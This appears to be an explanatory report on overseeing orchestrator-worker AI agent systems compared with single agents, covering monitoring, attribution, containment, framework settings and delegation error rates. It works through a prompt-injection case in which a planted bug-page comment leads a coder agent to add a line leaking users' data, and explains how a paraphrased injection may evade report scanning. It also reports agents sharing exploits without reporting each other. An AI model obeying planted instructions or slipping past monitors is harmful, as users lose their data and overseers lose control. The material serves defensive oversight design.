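# Oversight of orchestrator-worker AI agent systems compared with single agents

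## What an orchestrator-worker system is and what overseeing it requires

In an orchestrator-worker system, one AI agent (the orchestrator) splits a job into parts, assigns them to other agents (the workers), and combines their results. Developers build such systems for research, programming and customer service, and one that ran in 2026 had a thousand agents. Anyone responsible for such a system has to notice when an agent misbehaves, find where the problem began, and limit the damage. It is not obvious whether dividing the work makes this easier or harder than with a single agent.

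Misbehaviour here means any action that an agent's instructions or overseers do not permit. It may result from an ordinary error, a trick by an outsider, or a goal that the model pursues against its instructions.

### Agents, orchestrators and workers

An agent is a large language model (LLM) run in a loop with tools. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, so developers wrap it in software, called a framework, that offers it tools such as a web search, a file editor or a command line. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the framework carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model sees next. The model then writes another request or a final answer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" in its June 2025 account of its multi-agent research system (quoted in Willison, 2025).

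A model's context is the text available to it at a given moment. Its size is limited, to 200,000 tokens in Anthropic's 2025 system (a token is a word or part of one), and anything beyond the limit drops out. The framework can also keep a transcript, a record of the agent's messages and tool calls. Some transcripts include the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. An overseer needs to distinguish the transcript, which people can read afterwards, from the context, which shapes what the agent does next.

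In an orchestrator-worker system, the orchestrator is an ordinary agent whose tools include one for starting other agents, the workers, which developers often call subagents. Each agent normally has its own context. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe a hub-and-spoke topology, in which workers exchange messages with the orchestrator but not with each other. They point out that the workers generally cannot see the full task. If the orchestrator divides the job badly or picks the wrong worker, all the work that depends on that decision suffers.

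### One bug fix, done two ways

Suppose a software team asks one evening for a reported bug to be fixed and the fix released by morning. The bug report is on a public page where anyone can write. Publishing the fix requires release credentials, the digital keys that let their holder send an update to every user.

In the first version of this job, a single agent opens the bug report, finds the fault, edits the program, runs the tests and uses the credentials to publish. It does all of this in one context and leaves one transcript.

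In the second version, an orchestrator directs a reader that opens public bug reports, a coder that edits the program and a releaser that holds the release credentials. The orchestrator first splits the request into parts and plans their order. Anthropic's research system saved its plan to a separate memory so that the plan would survive if the context grew too long.

The orchestrator then writes a brief, the instructions for one worker. According to the 2025 account that Willison quotes, a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. The reader's brief might ask for a numbered list of the steps that reproduce the fault, drawn from this one page, with no attempt at a repair. Anthropic's engineers learned the value of such detail from early failures, when agents started 50 subagents for a simple query, searched endlessly for sources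 that did not exist, and distracted each other with updates.

The reader now runs its own loop. It may open forty comments and several linked files, and none of that text enters the orchestrator's context. The orchestrator receives a report, usually a summary. In an example from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a worker looks up a customer's order history of more than 2,000 tokens, and the main agent receives 50 to 100. The reader in the bug fix might return a few lines that name the affected version, the input that causes the crash and the file most likely at fault. If one of the comments contained text planted to steer an AI agent, the orchestrator would see only whatever trace of it remained in the reader's report.

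The orchestrator combines results throughout this job, because each part depends on the one before. It turns the reader's report into a brief for the coder, and the coder's report into a brief for the releaser. By the time the releaser acts, a detail from the bug page may have been rewritten as many as four times. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) lists as a weakness of the design that critical details often disappear after several handoffs.

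Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* warns against giving successive phases of the same work to different agents, because the phases share too much context. By that advice, the bug fix is a poor candidate for division. The reason to divide it anyway is to separate permissions. The single agent both reads text from strangers and publishes. In the second version, the agent that reads this text cannot publish anything, and a separate agent, which never opens the public page, does the publishing.

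### Other ways to arrange several agents

Agent teams also have a coordinator, and they differ from orchestrator-worker systems mainly in how long the workers run. Anthropic explains that an orchestrator starts a worker for one bounded task, and the worker ends when it has returned its result. Members of an agent team claim tasks from a shared queue and keep running across many assignments, building up context. That helps with work such as moving a large program to a new framework, where each member learns one component. But a member that read a misleading bug report during one assignment may still have it in context during the next.

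The term "agent team" has no settled meaning. Anthropic's April 2026 guide describes team members that cannot easily share intermediate findings. *Agent team* (Rijo, 2026) uses the term for agents that pick tasks from a shared list and can message each other directly, with or without a lead. Direct messages give a monitor more channels to read, so anyone assessing an "agent team" should first ask which kind it is.

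Peers with no hierarchy are even less like an orchestrator-worker system. In the design that Anthropic calls shared state, agents coordinate by reading and writing a common database or set of files, and no agent assigns work. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, gave agents without predefined roles a shared directory and tested them on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems. A team solved as many tasks as four times that number of agents working independently. However, independent agents could do better when computing power was short or progress was hard to measure.

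Hierarchy seems to suit current models, though the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents as working together efficiently when they treat each other like tools, with defined inputs and outputs, and as struggling when they interact as long-lived peers. But in one of its experiments, swarms of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based game, and a prompt that named one agent chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it made little difference. With or without this prompt, all the agents shared one forum and one code repository. An overseer should therefore check whether a hierarchy exists only in the prompt or also in the message channels and permissions.

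Real systems mix these designs. According to the April guide, a common hybrid uses an orchestrator for the overall job and shared state for the part that needs close collaboration.

### Why developers use several agents, and what they pay

The main attraction of orchestrator-worker systems in 2025 was that a worker could read in its own context and pass on a condensed result. This is useful for search, where an agent reads far more than it needs to keep. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 workers outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on its internal research evaluation. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 stock index. The multi-agent system found the answers by dividing the companies among its workers, while the single agent, which ran its searches one at a time, did not find them.

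In Anthropic's data, agents used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a multi-agent system used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. Some of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from using more tokens rather than from dividing the work among agents. Anthropic later said that multi-agent systems usually use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task, because agents duplicate context, exchange messages and summarise results for each other.

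The second reason is parallel work. The research system started three to five workers at once, and each worker used several tools at once. Together these changes cut research time on complex queries by up to 90% compared with running the same steps in sequence. However, according to Anthropic's later guide, multi-agent systems often take longer overall than single agents because they do much more computation, and their main benefit is thoroughness.

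Developers also divide work so that each agent can specialise. An agent with 20 or more tools tends to choose the wrong one, and some roles need conflicting instructions, such as to be patient with customers and strict about code. But the orchestrator then has to send each request to the right worker. Specialisation can also go too far. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents split by software role (planner, implementer, tester, reviewer) used more tokens on coordination than on the work.

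By late 2026 the advice had shifted towards fewer agents. The April guide had recommended the orchestrator-worker pattern as a starting point, but only for teams that had already decided they needed several agents. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026), published in October, recommends that companies consider merging many of their workers back into one agent. In comparisons across several business deployments, a single agent that loaded written instructions, called skills, as it needed them frequently beat the subagent design on quality, often with lower cost and less delay. *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one customer measured roughly twice the speed of its earlier multi-agent system, though the customers are anonymous. The October guidance keeps subagents for cases where a long context measurably harms performance, where tasks can run in parallel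 in contexts that nobody needs afterwards, or where one agent struggles with too many tools or conflicting instructions. It also lists "modular permissioning" as a benefit of subagents, which is the reason for splitting the work in the bug fix. A team that merges its agents to improve quality could therefore remove a safety boundary by accident.

Very large jobs are the clearest exception to the trend. Rijo cites 16 Claude agents that built a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how one lead agent and 999 helpers took 28.7 hours to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check step by step. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s. The lead split the problem and assigned the parts, but the helpers also claimed tasks and shared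 notes through a common database, so the system was a hybrid rather than pure hub-and-spoke.

Anthropic's first computer-checked proof of the theorem, in September, had taken dozens of agents and a researcher 11 days and about 6 billion output tokens. The larger team used a third as many, but a person reading those roughly 2 billion tokens day and night at 250 words a minute would still need about a decade.

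### Monitoring, attribution and containment

Monitoring means reading agents' activity to detect misbehaviour, and the monitor may be a person, a program or another model. A successful monitor catches most harmful actions early enough for someone to intervene, and raises few enough false alarms that people still take its alerts seriously. In the Fermat experiment, an automatic classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed the team's actions offline.

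Suppose a comment on the public bug page asks for a line of code that sends users' data to an outside address, and the coder adds it. Good monitoring would flag the line before release. With a single agent, the comment, the edit and the release appear in order in one transcript. In the team, the comment is in the reader's transcript and the edit is in the coder's, and each may look ordinary by itself. But the team's monitor also has a written brief for each worker. An edit that goes beyond the coder's brief should stand out, unless the brief already includes the planted request.

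The orchestrator is a natural choice to monitor the workers, but it often receives too little information to do so. Willison recommends a test-running subagent for large programs because it can keep the full output away from the main agent and report only the failures. An orchestrator that receives only failures cannot distinguish a clean run from one that skipped half the tests. Overseers also cannot count on agents to report each other. In a 2026 attack, OpenAI agents used exploits that other agents had shared on a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found no evidence so far that any agent had tried to report or stop the swarm. Those agents were not workers under an assigned orchestrator, so the case shows only that agents can fail to report each other. Reid and colleagues argue more generally that individually safe agents do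 not guarantee a safe group, and some experiments have found that teams behave worse than a single agent.

Attribution means establishing which agent, step or person caused an outcome. It succeeds when it identifies the earliest point at which a different action would have prevented the harm, with enough evidence for somebody to correct that point. In the case of the stray line of code, the reader may have passed on the request as if it were part of the bug, the orchestrator may have copied it into a brief, the coder may have gone beyond the brief, or the releaser may have skipped a check. With a single agent, it is clear which agent acted, so only the step has to be found. Orchestrator-worker systems are comparatively easy to trace among multi-agent designs. Anthropic considers an orchestrator's sequential decisions easier to follow than a cascade of events among agents that react to each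 other's messages.

Once the agent is found, it can still be unclear which person has to act. According to Cornelißen's summary, the October guidance describes companies where teams build overlapping subagents with no clear owner, and where each team tunes its own part while nobody measures the overall result. If one team maintains the reader and another the coder, each can show that its agent worked as designed.

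Containment means limiting what a misbehaving agent can affect and being able to stop it. In the bug fix, containment would succeed if a reader agent influenced by a planted comment could not publish anything, and if an order to stop halted all four agents before a faulty version reached users. Separate credentials only partly limit what the reader agent can affect. It cannot use the release keys, but its report can still pass through the orchestrator and influence the agent that can.

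Anthropic's April guide describes it as a drawback that the whole system halts when an orchestrator fails, whereas peer agents that share a database keep working when one of them fails. An overseer may well prefer the system that halts, assuming the workers stop when the orchestrator does. But a coding agent that has already started a long-running process on another machine may leave it running.

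## What agent frameworks pass down, pass back and record

A team of agents produces more text than a single agent doing the same bug fix, but no agent on the team sees all of it. The framework's settings determine what each agent sees and what an overseer can read afterwards.

Three products show how much these settings vary. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, delegates. OpenAI's *Agents API* introduces a paid service for developers that runs a managed version of Codex, OpenAI's own programming agent, and OpenAI's *Multi-agent* covers delegation in that service. Another OpenAI guide, also titled *Multi-agent*, described in July 2026 a separate trial version of delegation in the Responses API, OpenAI's general interface to its models.

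| Default | Claude Code | OpenAI Agents API | OpenAI Responses API (trial version, July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a worker starts with | A brief, the project's rules and the state of the code; in a "fork", the whole conversation | A task, in its own context | A task, plus as much of the conversation as the orchestrator chooses |
| What comes back | The final report | A result for the orchestrator to combine with others | The final answer |
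| Limits on workers | Three layers deep, 20 at once (both adjustable) | Six at once (adjustable) | Three at once (adjustable), with no fixed limit on depth |
| Files | Shared, with a separate copy as an option | Shared | Whatever the shared tools can reach |
| Tools and permissions | Same as the orchestrator's, with a few exceptions; developers can restrict each worker | Same external tools and credentials as the orchestrator | Same tools for every agent |
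| Record | One transcript per agent, linked by ID | One linked trace per turn, plus each worker's history | Actions labelled by agent, with messages between agents encrypted |

### What a worker receives

In Claude Code, a worker normally starts with a fresh context and a brief. Developers can build the same machinery into other software with the Claude Agent SDK. According to the SDK's guide, Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the brief is the only content the orchestrator passes to the worker. The worker does not see the user's request, the files the orchestrator has read or the results of earlier steps unless the orchestrator includes them in the brief. If the user had asked for a fix that leaves the program's network traffic unchanged, the coder would know about that requirement only if the orchestrator included it.

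The framework also adds text, including the project's written rules and a snapshot of the code repository's status. Two built-in workers, one for searching code and one for planning, start without either, which makes them faster and cheaper. Anthropic reasons that these workers don't need most of the rules, because the orchestrator still has them when it reads the workers' results. It advises users to restate any rule that a worker must follow itself. An overseer who finds that a worker broke a project rule should therefore check whether the worker received it.

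A fork is a worker that starts with a copy of the whole conversation, and by default Claude can now start one on its own. A fork has the user's exact words, any untrusted text in the orchestrator's context, and all of the orchestrator's tools. In the Responses API, the orchestrator decides how much of the conversation to pass to each worker it starts, so an overseer cannot tell from the configuration alone what a given worker received.

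Frameworks also differ in how much context a worker keeps between calls. Strands Agents clears a worker's context between calls by default. Claude Code creates a new worker for each call unless the orchestrator resumes an old one with its full history. If the reader agent had opened a malicious comment during its first call, resuming that agent would keep the comment in its context, while a new reader agent would start without it.

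### What comes back

The orchestrator receives only a worker's final message, so intermediate output stays out of the main conversation. OpenAI's *Subagents*, which covers Codex, warns that test logs and exploration notes can bury useful information and make a session less reliable over time. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* says this extra output also slows responses and raises costs.

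In one recorded session in OpenAI's *Tracing*, an orchestrator started two workers, one to run a command and one to fetch documents. The workers took in 123,379 tokens and wrote 1,132, including tool requests, so their reports amounted to less than 1% of what they had read. The input figure overstates the amount of distinct text, because a model rereads its context each time it responds, but the orchestrator still saw very little of the workers' evidence.

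A short report often omits where a claim came from. Suppose the reader agent reports that the crash happens when a file name is empty and that the fix must also contact a certain address. The first point may come from the project's maintainer and the second from an anonymous comment, but both now appear in the reader agent's words. The orchestrator cannot weigh the two sources differently unless the brief asked the reader agent to name them. The orchestrator may then shorten the report again in its answer to the user. Anthropic recommends that developers include an explicit instruction if they want the worker's words to reach the user unchanged.

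Developers noticed such losses early in OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents. In a June 2025 contribution to its documentation, jleguina (2025) warned that workers' summaries may remove details the orchestrator needs, and described an option that returns raw tool output instead. A month later, vrtnis (2025) reported that the JavaScript version returned only a worker's final text by default, so if a worker had paused to ask for a person's approval, the orchestrator did not receive the request.

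Claude Code labels each report with a notice that any instructions or claims of approval in it come from the worker and carry no authority from the user. It also scans reports for text that imitates the framework's own messages or mentions permission settings. The scan can flag such text and neutralise the imitations, but it does not judge whether the content is malicious. A planted request that the reader agent has paraphrased as an ordinary detail of the bug would probably pass, because it no longer looks like an instruction.

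A single agent also loses information when its context fills up and a framework such as Codex summarises the earlier work so that the agent can continue. Until then, however, the agent has the original text and can act on it directly, while an orchestrator never has that text.

### Calls and handoffs

The orchestrators described so far call each worker as a tool. The orchestrator sends a task, gets a result back and remains responsible for the answer. In a handoff, control of the conversation moves to another agent, which then deals with the user directly. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* bases the choice between calls and handoffs on which agent should own the final answer. Some frameworks offer both. In Docker's *Handoff Tool*, for example, a router agent can classify a request and hand the conversation to a specialist for the rest of the session, while a separate tool delegates a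 subtask and collects the result.

After a handoff, the first agent no longer directs the work, so the system stops being strictly an orchestrator-worker system. In a customer service system, for example, one agent might identify a billing problem and another might then take over to solve it.

A handoff loses less information than a call. OpenAI's *Handoffs* explains that in the Agents SDK, the receiving agent sees the entire earlier conversation by default. Developers can filter this history, and one ready-made filter removes all tool use. With that filter, the receiving agent sees its predecessor's conclusions but not the pages or test results behind them.

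In the bug-fix example, full handoffs would defeat the purpose of the team. If the reader agent handed its conversation to the coder, and the coder handed it to the releaser, the agent with the release credentials would also have a stranger's comments in its context. The ready-made filter would remove the text of the bug page, because it arrived through a tool, but would keep the reader agent's account of it. Calls are safer here because the releaser receives only a brief, although that brief may still contain a planted request.

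The two methods also leave different records. A call produces a brief and a report, which an overseer can compare with what the worker did. A handoff produces no report to a supervising agent and may not include a written task. In the Agents SDK, developers can require the first agent to give a reason for the handoff, and can log it. According to *Tracing*, the library's guide to its records, each handoff also appears as an event alongside the model's responses and tool calls. An investigator can see when control moved, but has to read the conversation to work out what the next agent was supposed to do.

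### Permissions, further workers and shared files

A worker in Claude Code has almost all of the orchestrator's tools unless the developer gives it a shorter list. It also inherits the permission mode, the setting that determines which actions need a person's approval. A developer can choose a stricter mode for one worker, but that choice has no effect if the main session accepts file edits automatically or skips approval. Similarly, in Codex, the choices a user makes during a session override the defaults in a worker's own file, according to OpenAI's settings guide *Subagents* as of June 2026. So an overseer needs to know which settings were in effect during the session, as well as those in the worker's file.

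An approval can also cover more than the person intends. When a background worker in Claude Code needs permission, the request names the worker. If the person grants permission for the rest of the session, it also applies to the orchestrator. However, a message from another agent never counts as a person's approval.

OpenAI's Agents API and Responses API make it harder to give each worker different powers. In the Agents API, workers inherit the orchestrator's connections to external tools and the credentials for them. They cannot use function tools, which run in the developer's own software, so a developer could prevent workers from publishing by making publication a function tool. The orchestrator would then be the agent that publishes, but workers could still publish if they could open a file containing the release credentials. In the Responses API, every agent has the same tools, but the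 developer's software runs the custom ones and could refuse a request to publish from the reader agent.

Workers may also start workers of their own. Claude Code allows three layers below the orchestrator, and Codex allowed one in June 2026. Each layer normally returns a single summary, so a detail found at the third layer reaches the orchestrator only if all three summaries include it. Anthropic's newer models delegate more readily. Claude Code instructs Claude Opus 5 not to start workers unless asked, but Anthropic advises developers to set numerical limits as well, because an instruction "only steers Claude" while the framework enforces the limits.

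Codex is moving in the same direction. In June, it started workers only when the user asked for them. By September, OpenAI had described a setting called Ultra in which the model can delegate suitable work without being asked. The same request may therefore produce one transcript or several, depending on whether the model delegates.

Some workers can message other agents without going through the orchestrator. In Claude Code, a worker with the messaging tool receives a list of the other named agents in the session and can write to them. OpenClaw, another agent framework, withholds message tools from workers by default.

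Workers can also pass information through shared files. In the Agents API, all agents in a session use one file system. Workers in Claude Code start in the orchestrator's working directory, though a developer can give a worker its own copy of the repository. If the reader agent saved its notes to a shared file and the coder opened it, the information would pass between them without appearing in any brief or report. An overseer would have to find the write in one agent's transcript and the matching read in the other's.

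### What the framework records

Claude Code keeps a separate transcript file for each worker. Messages from a worker carry the ID of the tool call that started it, which lets an investigator put the files in order. When the orchestrator's context fills up and Claude Code condenses it, the workers' transcripts do not change. So when a worker's short report omits evidence, the orchestrator doesn't see it, but a person can still find it in the worker's transcript.

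The Agents API assembles the linked record itself. Tracing is on by default. Each trace covers one turn, or cycle of work, and groups every model response and tool call under the agent that made it. A follow-up question starts a new turn and so a new trace. OpenAI builds the trace only after the turn ends, so it can help investigate a bad release but comes too late to stop one. A live event stream is available during the turn, but it can omit the text of messages between agents.

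An investigator can find out which worker ran a command by looking up the command's turn and reading the worker's ID there. But OpenAI's *Observability and usage* notes that the service does not indicate whether it has cut a command's output short, so the record of a test run that shows no errors may be incomplete.

The trial version in the Responses API leaves a less readable record because it encrypts the briefs and reports that agents send each other. A developer can see that the orchestrator started a coder, which agents exchanged messages and which agent requested each tool, but cannot read the messages. Summaries of the models' reasoning are also unavailable when delegation is on. If the coder added a malicious line, the developer could see which agent made the edit but not whether the orchestrator had asked for it in the brief. According to OpenAI, the newer Agents API allows either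 plain or encrypted messages.

Whether a record exists may depend on one setting. The Agents SDK records traces by default, but a developer can turn them off for one run or for all runs. Tracing is unavailable to organisations whose agreement with OpenAI rules out keeping any data. Microsoft's Agent Framework includes tracing, but developers have to switch it on. The same settings would apply to a single agent built with either framework, but a missing trace matters more for a team because an investigator may not even know how many agents took part.

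OpenAI lists clearer traces as one reason to add specialist agents, and a well-named worker with one narrow job can be easier to follow than a long transcript that mixes several jobs. But OpenAI also warns that splitting a job too early creates more traces and more places where someone has to approve an action.

### The records left by the bug fix

Suppose the software team sets up the bug fix in Claude Code. The team gives the reader agent only a web tool. The coder can read and edit files and run tests. Only the releaser is connected to the publishing service, because Claude Code lets a developer attach an external tool to one worker without making it available to the orchestrator.

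The orchestrator then briefs the three workers in turn, as before, and Claude Code scans and labels each report. The releaser picks up the edited files from the shared directory, so they never pass through the orchestrator's context.

By morning there are four transcripts, compared with one for a single agent.

| Evidence | Single agent | Team in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | In the transcript | In the orchestrator's transcript |
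| Text from the bug page | In the transcript | In the reader agent's transcript |
| Written tasks for each stage | None, unless the agent wrote a plan | Three briefs |
| Findings from each stage | Only what the agent happened to write down | Three reports |
| Edits and test results | In the transcript | In the coder's transcript |
| The act of publishing | In the transcript | In the releaser's transcript |
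| Order of events | The order of the transcript | IDs that link each worker to the call that started it |

The team leaves more evidence than the single agent. An investigator tracing the line of code that leaks users' data can look for the request in the coder's brief, then in the reader agent's report, then in the text of the bug page. A single agent's transcript may contain nothing between the comment and the edit that shows how the agent understood the comment.

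But the investigator needs all four files, and Claude Code deletes workers' transcripts after 30 days by default. If a user first noticed the leak in the sixth week, the reader agent's transcript would be gone unless the team had saved a copy or extended the retention period.

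## Delegation failures and how errors compound

The divided bug fix can go wrong at every brief and every report, even when no attacker is involved. The orchestrator may split the job badly or leave a requirement out of a brief. A worker may misread its part or go beyond it. The orchestrator may then accept a wrong report, or declare the job finished too soon. Each extra agent adds messages that can fail, but it could also notice a mistake. Whether a team is more reliable than a single agent depends on which effect is larger.

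### How delegation goes wrong

Much of the later work on these failures uses the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2025. It lists 14 types of failure in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate verification. Human experts read transcripts from popular frameworks and refined the list until separate annotators mostly agreed on how to apply it (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). A language model then labelled a larger set of transcripts.

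*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) re-analysed the published data, covering 1,642 transcripts from seven frameworks and five models. About three quarters of the transcripts contained at least one failure, and each of the three groups of failures appeared in more than half. These rates are out of date because the models are from 2025 or earlier. Some of the frameworks, such as ChatDev, also pass work between fixed roles without an orchestrator to assign it.

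None of MAST's 14 failure types specifically covers a badly divided task, perhaps because a division looks bad only when compared with a better way of doing the same job. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) makes that comparison in PlanCraft, a benchmark of crafting items in the video game Minecraft. A single agent made a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the item. A multi-agent team assigned the recipe to one worker, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third worker did anything necessary, and the coordination used up tokens that the team needed for reasoning.

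A brief can fail because the orchestrator does not know enough about the worker's tools. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) built a simulated customer service team in which the orchestrator talked to the customer and a database worker made every change. The orchestrator planned without seeing the database tools' definitions. The worker carried out only 25% of the orchestrator's 2,744 orders to change data exactly as written. Another 13% named a tool that did not exist and 19% used the wrong argument names, and the system corrected both. The worker refused or diverted 41% and reported back. In a small trial where the orchestrator could see the tool definitions, the worker executed 13 of 18 orders as written.

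Those corrections kept the work going, but they make monitoring harder. A monitor that flagged every difference between an order and the action that followed would have flagged about a third of these orders for wrong names alone.

Workers also misread briefs. Of the failures in MAST's data, 11.8% involved agents disobeying the task's instructions, 7.4% drifting away from the task, and 6.8% going ahead when they should have asked for clarification. In the bug fix, a brief might tell the coder to stop a crash that two faults could cause. A coder that cannot ask which fault the user means may rewrite both parts of the program, and so exceed its task.

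Reports can be wrong too, and the agent that receives one may not check it. Incorrect verification made up 9.1% of the failures in MAST's data. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a series of agents estimating a probability, in which the later agents settled on a confident figure without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance. Those agents ran in a fixed sequence without an orchestrator, but an orchestrator that reads only short reports could make the same mistake.

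Finally, a team can stop at the wrong time. Premature endings accounted for 6.2% of the failures in MAST's data. Yang and Shi's single agents failed because they made no change when the task required one in 126 of 1,950 conversations, compared with 268 of 1,950 for teams. Another 666 team conversations failed because the team ran out of tokens, even though its limit was four times the single agent's 75th-percentile token use per conversation.

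### What has changed with newer models

Newer models make fewer of these individual mistakes. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's categories to three models and found consistently fewer failures with Gemini-3-Flash. When verification failed, the task usually failed too.

According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), giving each agent its own context also prevents some older failures that come from a shared process, namely losing the conversation history, restarting the conversation and repeating steps. However, the paper studies agents that act for different people and have no common orchestrator.

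A more capable model may still be a poor critic of its peers. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that large models reached near-total consensus and corrected almost no errors, while small models stayed more independent. The paper attributes this to stronger models writing more persuasive justifications, which make other agents more likely to defer. This evidence concerns agents that influence each other in general, so it does not settle how an orchestrator would behave if explicitly instructed to check its workers.

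### The arithmetic of long jobs

Even a small error rate matters in a long job. Suppose a job has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and a single failed step ruins the result. The chance that all 100 steps succeed is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

A checker that examines every step and repairs 80% of the errors would cut the chance that a step ends up wrong from 1% to 0.2%, and raise the chance that the whole job succeeds to 82%. But the checker may share some of the worker's blind spots. If it cannot detect half of the worker's errors and repairs 80% of the rest, it repairs only 40% of the total. That leaves 0.6% of steps wrong, and the job succeeds 55% of the time.

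In general, the chance of success is (1 − p(1 − c(1 − s)))ⁿ, where n is the number of steps, p is the chance that a step goes wrong, s is the share of errors that the checker cannot see, and c is the share of the errors it can see that it repairs.

| Checker | Steps still wrong | Chance that all 100 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% |
| Repairs 80% of errors | 0.2% | 82% |
| Cannot see half of the errors, repairs 80% of the rest | 0.6% | 55% |
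| Repairs 80% of errors, but spoils one correct step in 200 | 0.7% | 50% |

The last row shows how an orchestrator that rewrites good work can undo much of the benefit of checking. The other three assume that the checker does no damage. All four assume that errors are independent, that any remaining error ruins the job, and that the checker examines every step.

Real errors tend to cluster, with many in a hard job and none in an easy one. For the same average error rate, clustering lets more jobs finish without any error than the formula predicts. Later steps can also expose earlier mistakes, as when a failing test reveals a bad edit. The formula applies to a single agent as much as to a team, since a single agent can check its own steps. But it checks them with the same model and context that produced the error, so it probably shares more of the blind spots than a separate checker would.

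Delegation adds steps where errors can occur, because each brief can be misunderstood. He estimated from MAST's data that about one brief in sixteen, or 6%, leads to work that departs from the brief. If each brief fails independently with probability q, the chance that at least one of h briefs fails is 1 − (1 − q)ʰ. That gives 17% for the three briefs in the bug fix and 47% for a job with ten.

The 6% figure is probably too high for current systems. The models behind it are old, and failing runs tend to produce extra briefs, which inflates the estimate. The evidence that failures rise with the number of briefs comes mostly from one framework, Magentic.

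*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) applies similar reasoning to workers that handle separate parts in parallel. If one uncaught error spoils the combined result, a team of n workers fails at most n times as often as one worker. An orchestrator that catches a share d of the errors lowers that limit to n(1 − d). With four workers, it would have to catch about three quarters of the errors to make the team as reliable as one worker. This comparison disadvantages the team because the one worker handles only one part, whereas a single agent that did all four would have four chances to fail.

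### What central orchestrators did in experiments

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (eight on two of the benchmarks), for a total of 260 configurations. In independent teams, the workers never communicate, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. Centralised teams have an orchestrator, decentralised teams debate as peers, and hybrid teams have an orchestrator but also let workers message each other. Single agents and teams had matched reasoning budgets.

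The effect of a central orchestrator depended heavily on the task.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | With an orchestrator | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | About 32% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
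| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

In the financial tasks, one worker could study regulation and news while others read company filings or assessed the effect on operations, without needing each other's results. In PlanCraft, each action depended on the previous one. The results for software repair and command-line tasks are less certain because each configuration attempted only 20 problems.

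The paper also gives each topology an error amplification factor, which estimates, from the tokens in the transcripts, how much extra work coordination failures caused. The factor is 1 for the single agent, 4.4 for centralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid, 7.8 for decentralised and 17.2 for independent ones. When Kim and colleagues compared failure rates directly, the teams' rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of single agents. The factor is not a ratio of failure rates, since single agents failed 53% of the tasks on average and no team could fail even twice as often. It also did not significantly predict success once their statistical model accounted for other measures, such as efficiency.

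Still, the ranking fits the idea that orchestrators catch some errors. The rate at which agents overlooked facts they already had was 16% to 25% for single agents and 8.3% with an orchestrator. Contradictions also fell with an orchestrator, while independent teams showed little improvement on either measure. But centralised teams solved 46.3% of tasks on average and single agents 46.6%, so losses elsewhere offset whatever the orchestrators gained by catching errors.

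Kim and colleagues proposed a practical rule, based on their data, that extra agents help when a single agent solves less than about 45% of the tasks and hurt when it solves more. The statistical support for this rule weakened once they allowed for having only six benchmarks. Terminal-Bench also does not fit the rule, since single agents solved 34% of its tasks and an orchestrator still made the results worse.

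Yang and Shi tested the rule in a preregistered study of about 7,950 simulated customer service conversations. They compared teams with single agents across combinations of model and business type. In the 13 combinations that passed their basic technical checks, the team did worse 12 times and tied once. The team lost by 13 and 22 percentage points in the two combinations where the rule clearly predicted a benefit. Without the token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, in one case using 5.5 times as many tokens. However, changing the simulated customer turned the one tie into a 10-point gain for the team.

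For an overseer, harmful changes matter more than the overall score. Wrongful database changes caused 55 failures among the single agents' 1,950 conversations and 43 among the teams', a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team included a policy adviser, but it could not block an order. Yang and Shi outlined a version with a veto but did not test it. Their orchestrator also lacked the tool definitions, so this is a poor test of how well a better-informed orchestrator would do.

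*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) instead attributes the diminishing returns to agents reading each other's output without limit. It reports gains up to 128 agents with a different design, but that design has no orchestrator or assigned jobs, so the result does not show that a system with a central orchestrator would scale equally well.

### Errors that agents share

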